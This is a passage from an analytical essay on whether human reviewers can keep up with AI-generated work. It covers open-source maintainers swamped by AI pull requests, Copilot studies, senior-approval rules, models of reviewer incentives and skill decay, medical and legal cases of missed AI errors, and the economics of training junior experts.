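This objection is weaker against the finding about reviews. People who write a lot of code probably review a lot too, so a return to normal should have reduced core developers' reviews, but they rose.

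The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, so in all the results, anything else that changed in Python or JavaScript projects that year could look like an effect of the tool. Rework had followed similar trends in both groups of projects before the launch, which is reassuring, but that check doesn't cover individual developers' reviews. Rework also falls mainly on the person who submitted the change, unless it leads to another round of review.

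The early Copilot only suggested code as people typed. AI agents now write entire pull requests, so the effect on reviewers may be much larger.

### Maintainers who got the tool themselves

When GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, it offered free access to maintainers of leading open-source projects, which it defined as those above a cutoff in a ranking based on a secret formula. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this cutoff as a natural experiment in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*.

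Maintainers didn't know the formula, so they couldn't steer their projects across the line. Those just inside it should therefore resemble those just outside in everything except free access, much as if a lottery had assigned it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers within 100 places of the line on either side and found no clear difference between the two groups in number of followers or importance to their projects.

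In the first year, free access raised coding from 43 to 49 percent of maintainers' recorded activity and cut project management from 40 to 30 percent. Project management includes sorting and closing problem reports, assigning work and reviewing pull requests. The eligible maintainers did less reviewing and moved to smaller projects, where they worked with far fewer people. Both effects shrank after the first year but were still present after two.

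Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, because people with management duties can return to the work they are best at. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), presented AI as a possible relief for overburdened maintainers. Problems reported to projects just inside the cutoff also stayed open about 44 fewer days on average.

The main effect, a fall of 10 percentage points in the average share of project management, seems too large, though. Only about 16 percent of eligible maintainers near the line used Copilot at all that year, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even if all of those users had started from the average share and given up project management entirely, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points. Either people who never used Copilot changed their work too, perhaps because their colleagues used it,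 or something else differed at the line.

The estimates also look more precise than they are. They come from about 270,000 weekly records, but these cover only a few thousand people, and each person's record is a running total that barely changes from week to week. GitHub helped fund the study, and two of its five authors worked for GitHub and Microsoft, which is another reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

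### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies could be right about reviewing, because they make different comparisons. Suppose maintainers used to review 10 pull requests a week. After contributors start using AI, maintainers without Copilot have to review 13, while those with Copilot review 12 because they spend more time on small projects of their own. Maintainers with Copilot then review 8 percent less than those without it, but 20 percent more than they did before contributors used AI.

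The comparison at the eligibility line isolates the effect of giving one person the tool. It leaves out the growth in contributions, because that growth affects maintainers on both sides of the line. The study of Microsoft's projects measures the effect of making the tool available to a project's contributors, including its core developers. Firms that give everyone an AI assistant are closer to this second case.

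A maintainer who moves to a smaller project may also leave reviews for others to do. If so, the tool reduces one senior person's work but adds to the work of those who stay. Hoffmann and colleagues follow people rather than the pull requests they stopped reviewing, so their results don't show who took over those reviews.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on coding. Copilot seems to have led the eligible maintainers to code more. Microsoft's core developers were among the people most likely to have the preview, so they should have coded more too if it affected them the same way. This makes the 19 percent fall in their coding doubtful. The evidence that they review more is modest but plausible.

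Data from firms are consistent with the rise in reviewing but can't show whether senior people do the extra work. In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8 percent of reviews, but that reviewer could be a junior employee who wrote it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of people reviewing rose by half, so some of the work went to new reviewers.

### How open-source maintainers have responded

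By 2026, AI had made pull requests so easy to write that some projects received more than their maintainers could read. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

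In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb writes that he now gives priority to people who use the software. He used to think that maintainers owed every contributor a careful review, because a pull request took effort and showed commitment to the project. Now someone can produce a pull request from a short prompt, and contributors often answer his comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI text.

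DataFusion has made several changes to protect its reviewers' time:

- Contributors without permission to change the code directly can have only three pull requests open at a time.
- The project declines pull requests from agents that work without meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers more readily close pull requests from prolific authors who leave comments unanswered or reply with raw AI output.
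- Automatic tests run on contributors' own GitHub accounts, after waits for the project's shared machines reached more than seven hours on some days.

The cap would have cut the account with 12 pull requests to three, but it can't keep the total down when many more people contribute. The number of open pull requests was still rising in December.

Lamb also asks for changes more often. One author's first version changed more than 1,200 lines, and the merged version had 191. Asking for changes shifts more of the work to the author, but someone experienced still has to see that a shorter version is possible. Some maintainers also seem to approve changes just because an AI agent did, so Lamb has begun to go through pull requests that others have already approved, which adds to the checking a senior person has to do.

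Other open-source projects report problems like DataFusion's. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. At projects with more than 50 contributors, respondents estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. The question combined bad code with AI code, so the answers don't measure either one separately. But the large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers' main worry was burnout.

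Three in four maintainers in the survey use AI to help vet contributions. Respondents who use AI said they write code in about half the time and need over 40 percent less time to review it. Total review time may not fall, though. If contributors use the time they save to write twice as many changes, and each takes 40 percent less time to review, reviewers will spend 20 percent more time than before.

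Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, interviewed maintainers who use AI. Harlan Wilton uses AI reviewers as a first filter, which leaves less for a maintainer to read. Michael Neale sometimes relies on one in place of a second opinion when no other person is available to approve a change. Aaron Powell, who works at Microsoft, is more critical of code he knows AI wrote, which may offset some of the time AI saves.

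Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors who send unneeded changes do so to improve their GitHub profiles, which recruiters look at. He also receives more pull requests from people who would once have reported a problem instead. A maintainer can act on a good report without reading any code, but has to check a proposed fix line by line. According to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026), some contributions need so much work that maintainers could write the solution faster themselves.

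GitHub announced in 2026 that maintainers could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*). It has since promoted limits on pull requests, which Moraes and Wolf (2026) describe in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

A few projects have gone further and replaced outside contributors with their own AI agents. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that tldraw and Flue no longer accept outside pull requests. Vercel, a web development company, used agents on a backlog of over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests in its AI SDK project. In these systems, agents typically sort the requests, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person merges the result. Maintainers who direct their own agents can at least decide how much work arrives and when.

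The number of bad contributions may already be falling in some places. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, finds that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them and usually closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. But the count includes only the pull requests that maintainers notice and bother to label, so it could fall because they are tired of labeling.

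Better contributions don't necessarily mean less checking. Zorz reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described his project in 2025 as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 these had stopped, but he was getting more and more good reports, nearly all written with AI. Each good report leads to a fix that somebody has to write and review, which takes longer than dismissing a bad report.

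This problem is probably worst in open source, where outsiders lose nothing by wasting a maintainer's time. Inside a firm, the author and the reviewer have the same employer, so a manager can tell a junior to explain a change before sending it, or count the reviewer's time against the junior's output. But a firm can't stop accepting work from its own staff, and seniors can't ignore a colleague's work as easily as a stranger's.

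### Rules that require senior approval

Some firms set rules for who reviews AI-written code. In Chen and Stratton's interviews, one engineer said their company requires senior approval for such code after it caused outages. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The report followed a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. Amazon disputed the account and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, so this case is weak evidence of how common such rules are.

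Under an order like this, seniors have more changes to approve as AI use spreads, even if total output stays the same. Suppose a team has two senior and eight junior developers, and each junior submits five changes a week. If a quarter of the juniors' 40 changes involve AI, each senior has to approve five. If 90 percent do, each has to approve 18. Juniors who used to review each other's work can no longer give final approval to most of it, however well they know the code.

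The order also treats a corrected comment and a new payment system alike if both involved AI. A rule based on risk would send fewer changes to senior people and would also cover dangerous changes that people wrote without AI.

Firms may also struggle to tell which changes involved AI. In Vanderose's study, contributors disclosed using AI in only 14 percent of pull requests, and about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention it. Employees whose tools keep records can't hide it as easily as volunteers can. But some people will have a reason not to disclose AI use if it means waiting for a senior engineer to review their work.

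The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the association's existing model rules of professional conduct, including those on supervision, to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm should set clear policies on the use of AI. Supervising lawyers should make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people under them meet their professional obligations when they use it. How much checking a lawyer has to do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules.

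These duties don't require a partner to recheck every draft. An associate can verify the citations, and the partner can make sure the firm has a reliable procedure for doing so. But a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a proper basis. That lawyer therefore has to answer for the whole document, including any AI errors they missed.

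Audit standards also make a senior person responsible while letting others do much of the checking. Under the international standard ISA 220 (Revised), the partner in charge of an audit is responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the team's work. The partner must review the records of significant matters and judgments but can leave most of the remaining review to experienced team members. The American standard AS 1201 bases the amount of supervision on the risks involved and on the knowledge and skill of the person doing the work. A junior auditor who uses AI to attempt work beyond their ability should therefore get closer supervision.

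This division of labor may protect partners from some of the growth in AI output. If AI doubles the number of routine documents but leaves the number of difficult judgments unchanged, managers will have much more to read, but partners may not. Senior engineers lack this protection at a company that requires senior approval for every AI-assisted change. The standards specify only who is responsible, so a firm would need its own time records to learn whose hours have increased.

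### What researchers haven't measured

Few studies record reviewers' rank. The study of Microsoft's projects defines core developers by how many commits they made, so a junior developer who commits often can count as core, and a senior architect who rarely writes code can count as peripheral. Hoffmann and colleagues include only maintainers of leading projects, so their sample is experienced. But their measures of ability, such as followers and years on GitHub, aren't job grades. A firm could match its review records to its personnel records and see directly whether senior employees' share of the reviewing has grown.

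Studies also rarely report how unevenly people share the reviews. Suppose 100 people do 1,000 reviews a month, and the busiest ten do 300 of them. If AI raises the total to 1,200, the average rises from 10 to 12 however the extra reviews are shared. The busiest ten will do 360 if everyone's load grows in proportion, but 500 if they take on all the extra reviews, a rise of 67 percent. Researchers could calculate the busiest tenth's share from GitHub records, which name each reviewer. They would also need to know how long each review took, since a senior person who gets only the hardest changes can be overloaded without doing more reviews than anyone else.

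## Do reviewers under load miss more errors?

Approval takes longer at firms that adopt AI agents, and the delay appears in their records. Careless approval is harder to see. An oversight gap is work that counts as checked although nobody checked it well enough to find its errors.

A firm may check too little because its reviewers are overloaded, but economists have also shown why a rational firm may do so even when its reviewers have plenty of time.

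### Paying people to find rare errors

Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found in 2025 that getting reviewers to pay attention becomes more expensive as AI improves. A firm usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checked something, so it has to reward results. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as a careful one. Knowledge at Wharton summarizes their argument in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

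Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e finds an error with probability q(e). The finished work is then right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

As p shrinks, effort makes less difference to this number. If the firm pays a fixed bonus for each correct output, the bonus has to grow in proportion to 1/p.

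Suppose a careful check finds every error but takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, and each error that gets out costs the firm $1,000. The reviewer earns a bonus for each output that goes out without an error. When the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 percent, it must be at least $100, and the firm pays it on every output.

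| AI error rate | Bonus needed per output | Expected damage per unchecked output | Cheaper for the firm | Cost to the firm per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | Paying for checks | $10 |
| 5% | $20 | $50 | Paying for checks | $20 |
| 3% | $33 | $30 | Accepting errors | $30 |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | Accepting errors | $10 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | Accepting errors | $1 |

A check is worth the reviewer's effort at any error rate above 0.1 percent, but this firm stops paying a bonus for checks once the rate falls to about 3.2 percent. If it keeps its reviewers without the bonus, they will approve work they haven't read carefully.

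The problem is less severe if the firm can punish missed errors. At an error rate of 1 percent, a $100 fine per missed error would also make checking worthwhile, and would cost the firm nothing as long as reviewers were careful. Yin and colleagues rule out negative pay, which is realistic for most employees, but fear of dismissal or a bad reputation works partly like a fine. More complicated bonuses may also be cheaper. Yin and colleagues prove a minimum for any bonus rule that rewards only accuracy, and it grows much more slowly than the simple bonus as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum triples when the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, while the simple bonus rises a hundredfold.

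Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the firm puts a known error into 5 percent of outputs and pays $20 for each one a reviewer corrects, checking earns the reviewer an average of $1 per output, however good the AI is. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. In a working business, somebody also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

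Knowledge at Wharton lists three other ways firms may respond: delaying adoption, relying entirely on AI and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third has some experimental support. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with an algorithm's recommendations. Recruiters with a better algorithm made less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one.

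### Losing the skill to check

In a 2026 working paper, James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of the Tuck School of Business model a longer-term problem, in which people who stop examining AI output gradually lose the ability to judge it. Shumsky and Taylor explain the model in the Tuck podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. They think the danger is greatest when AI is usually right but sometimes wrong, because people keep checking an AI they know is bad, and a perfect one doesn't need checking. Between those extremes, improving the AI can lower profits, because workers are more tempted to pass its answers along unchecked and the firm has to pay more to keep them attentive.

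The example above shows the same pattern even without any loss of skill. The firm's cost per output triples when the error rate falls from 10 to 3 percent, and returns to its starting level only when the error rate reaches 1 percent.

A firm can't restore lost expertise as quickly as it can raise a bonus. According to Shumsky, skill fades faster in complex tasks, and firms doing such work tend to have either mostly non-experts who rely on AI or highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. He also says that easier retraining can make people less careful, because they expect to catch up later.

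*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need to keep a skill. Let h be the share of cases they work on actively, π the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which they learn from its failures and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. Skill holds steady or grows if φπh is at least γ(1 − h), which requires

h ≥ γ/(φπ + γ).

If φ and γ are equal and the AI fails in 30 percent of cases, people have to work actively on 77 percent of cases to stay skilled. If the AI fails in 10 percent, they have to work on 91 percent, because each case is less likely to teach them anything. That 91 percent drops to 65 percent if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as working through a failure. Nobody has measured these rates well enough to say what a real firm would need, but in this model keeping people skilled uses up much of the time AI saves.

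Caosun and Aral (2026) find in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a manager who fully foresees the loss of skill may rationally adopt AI, trading workers' expertise for higher output now.

### Did doctors get worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors there did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced an AI detection tool and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

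The study compares two periods without a control group, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. Workload is another possible cause. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, of which 734 were done with AI. If this increase reflects a heavier workload, the doctors may have missed more because they were hurried or tired.

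Healthcare in Europe reports that doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, which is more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before the centers had it. Since AI raised detection in randomized trials, this drop may mean that the patients or the pace of work changed too. The doctors may also have become less attentive even with the tool switched on.

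Detection rates fell more in centers where they had started higher. This could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good three months, a problem that also affects the study of core developers at Microsoft. Endoscopists elsewhere have used AI for longer and kept up their detection rates, with no sign of lost skill. The Polish study is a good reason to test people without AI now and then, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

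### Longer chains of AI work, fewer looks

People may also check less because firms reorganize the work around AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. AI can do several steps in a row, and a person looks only at the final result. For example, an AI may fetch data, analyze it and draft a report, while a data scientist reads only the report.

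If a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, adding a step adds no checking per attempt, but it makes the chain more likely to fail, and after a failure the AI has to start again. With three steps that each succeed with probability q, a person who checks every step does 3/q checks on average, while a person who checks only the end does 1/q³. Suppose all checks take equally long. If q is 0.5, checking every step is quicker, at 6 checks compared with 8. If q is 0.9, checking only the end is quicker, at 1.4 checks compared with 3.3. The firm switches to a single check at the end once q passes about 0.58, so a small improvement in AI can cause a sudden drop in how many steps anyone checks.

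In the model this is harmless, because checking the final result reveals any earlier failure. In practice, a report can read well even if the AI used the wrong data. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports in three steps, with an error in 2 percent of the results at each step, or 60 errors in all. A reviewer who checks each step and finds 80 percent of the errors misses 12. If the same reviewer reads only the reports, and finds 80 percent of the errors from the last step but 40 percent of those from earlier steps, they miss 28.

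Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to come one after another in an occupation's workflow. This supports the idea that AI works in chains, but their data don't show how often people check the results.

### How many errors people catch

Much of the recent evidence on how well people catch AI errors comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

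| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's, and no patient depended on the answers, so the results show that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

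An AI can also mislead people by not flagging something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. This matters especially if AI is used to pick out the doubtful cases, because people may pay less attention to the cases it leaves unmarked.

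Other studies also find that less experienced people miss more errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors edited notes drafted by AI. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the false description, but the least experienced one left it in. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* similarly found that radiology residents with more training were much less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, though it tested only 20 residents.

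The kind of expertise matters as well as the amount. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experts rely on AI too much especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. In Xu and colleagues' model, people can't verify anything beyond their own knowledge, but real experts may not notice where their knowledge ends.

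Reviewers who know that AI advice can be wrong may still be misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This may be why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others. It takes a doctor seconds to inspect a spot that AI has marked on a scan, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a randomized trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could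 easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what it got right, so adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve the result. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people working with AI.

Still, human review can remove many errors when people know the case and expect mistakes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that editing by clinicians cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions were harder to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

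### What workload and time pressure add

Few of these experiments vary how much people have to check or how long they have. An exception is a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images. In 7 percent of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

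In 2015, before AI wrote much code, Kononenko and colleagues studied code review at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They found that 54 percent of the changes that passed review introduced bugs, and that reviewers' workload and experience were both related to how well they reviewed. Busy reviewers may get the most difficult changes, so the study can't show that workload itself made them miss more errors.

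Rare errors may be a bigger problem than long queues. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images like those from a baggage scanner. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI work respond in the same way, a more reliable AI will make fewer errors, but reviewers will miss a larger share of them. At the rates in the study, searchers would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first 1,000 images and three of ten in the second. The total damage from missed errors would therefore still fall, unless the remaining errors were much worse.

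A lighter load may also help people concentrate. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms and supported the radiologists who read them. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, while the cancers they found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings didn't rise, which suggests that the radiologists weren't missing more of the dangerous ones. The trial doesn't separate the effect of less reading from the effect of the AI's help, but it shows that people can spend much less time checking without missing more.

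### Who approved the errors

Some failures have become public because a court or client found errors that a senior person or firm had approved. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the filing because his colleague wasn't admitted to practice in that court. The signer read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up the cases. He trusted his colleague of more than 25 years, who had trusted ChatGPT. He clearly had a duty to check, and nothing in the case suggests that he was too busy to do so.

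In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, the division of labor was more to blame. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put its contents into their brief. Nobody at either firm checked the 27 citations. About nine were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Both firms were responsible under the rules, but neither had assigned anyone to check the research. The second firm's lawyers also didn't know that AI had produced it, so they had no particular reason to be suspicious.

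Deloitte's case is harder to explain. In October 2025, the consulting firm agreed to repay the last installment of a contract worth about A$440,000 with the Australian government. Its report, on an automated system for penalizing job seekers, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the government department said the recommendations hadn't changed. The public record doesn't show who checked the report or how much time they had, so overload, misplaced trust and unclear responsibility for checking are all possible explanations. But anyone could have discovered in minutes, without special expertise, that a cited work didn't exist.

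The duty to check the Epic Sepsis Model was unclear in a different way. Hundreds of American hospitals used this software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors could judge each alert, but it was up to the hospitals or the supplier to check how well the system worked across a whole hospital because, as Sánchez points out, someone who sees one patient at a time can't tell.

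None of these cases shows that overload caused the failure, but this is only weak evidence against overload as a cause, because court orders and refunds rarely come with records of people's working hours. Public cases also overrepresent errors that an outsider can prove, such as an invented citation, while a tired partner who misses a badly worded clause may never learn of the mistake.

More liability won't necessarily help either. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the users of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The lawyers in both cases already faced sanctions for false citations, but they didn't look up the citations.

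### Careful review or formal approval?

In Chen and Stratton's data, reviews took longer but bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly, which suggests delay more than a gap in oversight.

But firms also submitted over a third more pull requests, so if the number of bug reports stayed the same, reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. Either reviewers caught more faults or a smaller share of the faults they missed was reported. Longer reviews are ambiguous too, because AI-written code may take longer to understand. A reviewer can spend 60 percent more time on a change and still miss more if it is twice as hard to follow.

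Approval records can't show whether reviewers under load miss more errors, because the records look the same whether or not the reviewer understood the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls approval without comprehension meaningless and proposes audits to check whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. It also argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. An auditor could ask a reviewer to explain what a change does and how it might fail. This would expose a reviewer who hadn't read it, though a good explanation doesn't prove the reviewer would have found an error.

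Firms could also record how often reviewers reject or correct AI work, as Sánchez suggests. But that rate falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop checking, so a firm also needs to know how many errors the work contained. It could have independent experts recheck a random sample of approved work, but this is slow when errors are rare. Estimating a reviewer's catch rate to within about 8 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. If 2 percent of outputs contain an error, the experts would have to examine about 5,000 outputs.

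By planting errors, the firm can make the same measurement with 100 outputs, because it already knows what is wrong with each one. Planted errors also work as the regular test Taylor recommends of whether staff can still spot mistakes. They should include omissions and errors from early steps in a chain, which people are more likely to miss, because a test with only obvious errors would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The firm should test people both with and without their AI tools.

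To find out whether load makes reviewers miss more errors, firms would have to vary it. They could randomly assign some reviewers 10 changes a day and others 15, plant the same kinds of errors in both sets, and compare the shares that reviewers catch. The firm has a queue if the busier reviewers take longer to respond but catch the same share, and an oversight gap if they respond as quickly as the others but catch a smaller share. Most firms probably couldn't tell the two apart today, since few of the organizations in LeadDev's survey track even the defects that reach users.

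## Will there be enough experts to check AI work later?

A firm can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers check AI work today, but this doesn't train new reviewers. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating routine work removes the training that turns novices into experts. Two other economic models show more precisely when automation undermines training.

### How novices pay for their training

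A firm that teaches general skills may never get its money back, because the people it trains can leave for a rival. Firms get around this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI can review a contract for a few dollars, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

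Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. The novice has no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the expert takes payment in work and passes on knowledge slowly. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI changes the bargain by raising both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the level a novice must reach to do anything AI can't do almost for free, and the ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. Training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI if the ceiling is more than e (about 2.718) times the floor.

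A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the expert keeps everything the novice produces during training. The novice could leave at any time and earn a living from what they already know, so to keep them, the expert has to teach them enough each year to raise their output by 10 percent. The expert chooses only how much to teach at the start.

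| Novice's yearly output at the start | Years of training | Value of the novice's work to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

A novice's output grows at the interest rate during training, so each year of training is worth the same in today's money, and the total value is the novice's starting output times the number of years. That value is highest when the novice starts at 1/e, or 0.37, of full output. AI that can replace only a novice with an output of 0.3 therefore changes nothing. If AI can replace a novice with an output of 0.8, the expert has to start the novice at that level, which shortens training to about two years and halves its value. A firm would then stop training people if its other training costs exceeded the value of 1.8 years of full output.

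If the same AI also doubled what a trained person could produce, training would last 9.2 years and be worth 7.3, twice its previous value. The ceiling would be only 2.5 times the floor, so training can remain profitable even below the threshold. The danger arises when AI improves at novices' work much faster than it makes experts more productive. To judge its own risk, a firm would have to compare what its best-trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone.

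Checking AI's work could become the useful work novices do in exchange for training, provided their checks save experts time. In Xu and colleagues' model, that happens only when AI works on problems the novices could have solved themselves.

### Whom novices learn from

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can harm training even if every novice still has a job. In this model, each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Experts differ in skill, and to produce anything, an expert needs several novices to do routine work. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they work with. Because the best experts each train several people, their methods spread and output grows.

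In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ.

N is the amount of routine work each expert's project needs, I is the part that machines do, and N − I is the number of novices each expert hires. The last term, θ, is between 0 and 1 and larger when there are more exceptionally skilled experts to learn from. Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, so each expert hires 1.7 novices and output grows by 30 percent per generation. If machines did another 0.3 units of the work, each expert would hire 1.4 novices and growth would fall to 18 percent.

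The best experts need fewer novices, so some novices go to work for weaker experts who couldn't hire anyone before. Output rises at first, because machines do routine work better than novices and more experts are producing. But some novices now learn from worse experts, and later teach what they learned to their own novices. They would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so the most they can offer is to work for free.

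Growth therefore slows if fewer novices work with the best experts, but not if AI saves these experts enough supervision time to take on more projects. In the example, they would need to run about a fifth more projects to train as many people as before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. New kinds of work that need many novices would also raise growth, and checking AI output might be one if leading experts hired novices to do it.

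Real novices don't absorb everything their mentors know, but there is evidence that working near experienced people helps them learn. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a Fortune 500 firm, where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced ones got more feedback and later wrote better code.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do, then compares how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment for this age group in the exposed occupations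 is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, since those already in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than others. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rose where they use it mostly to extend their own work.

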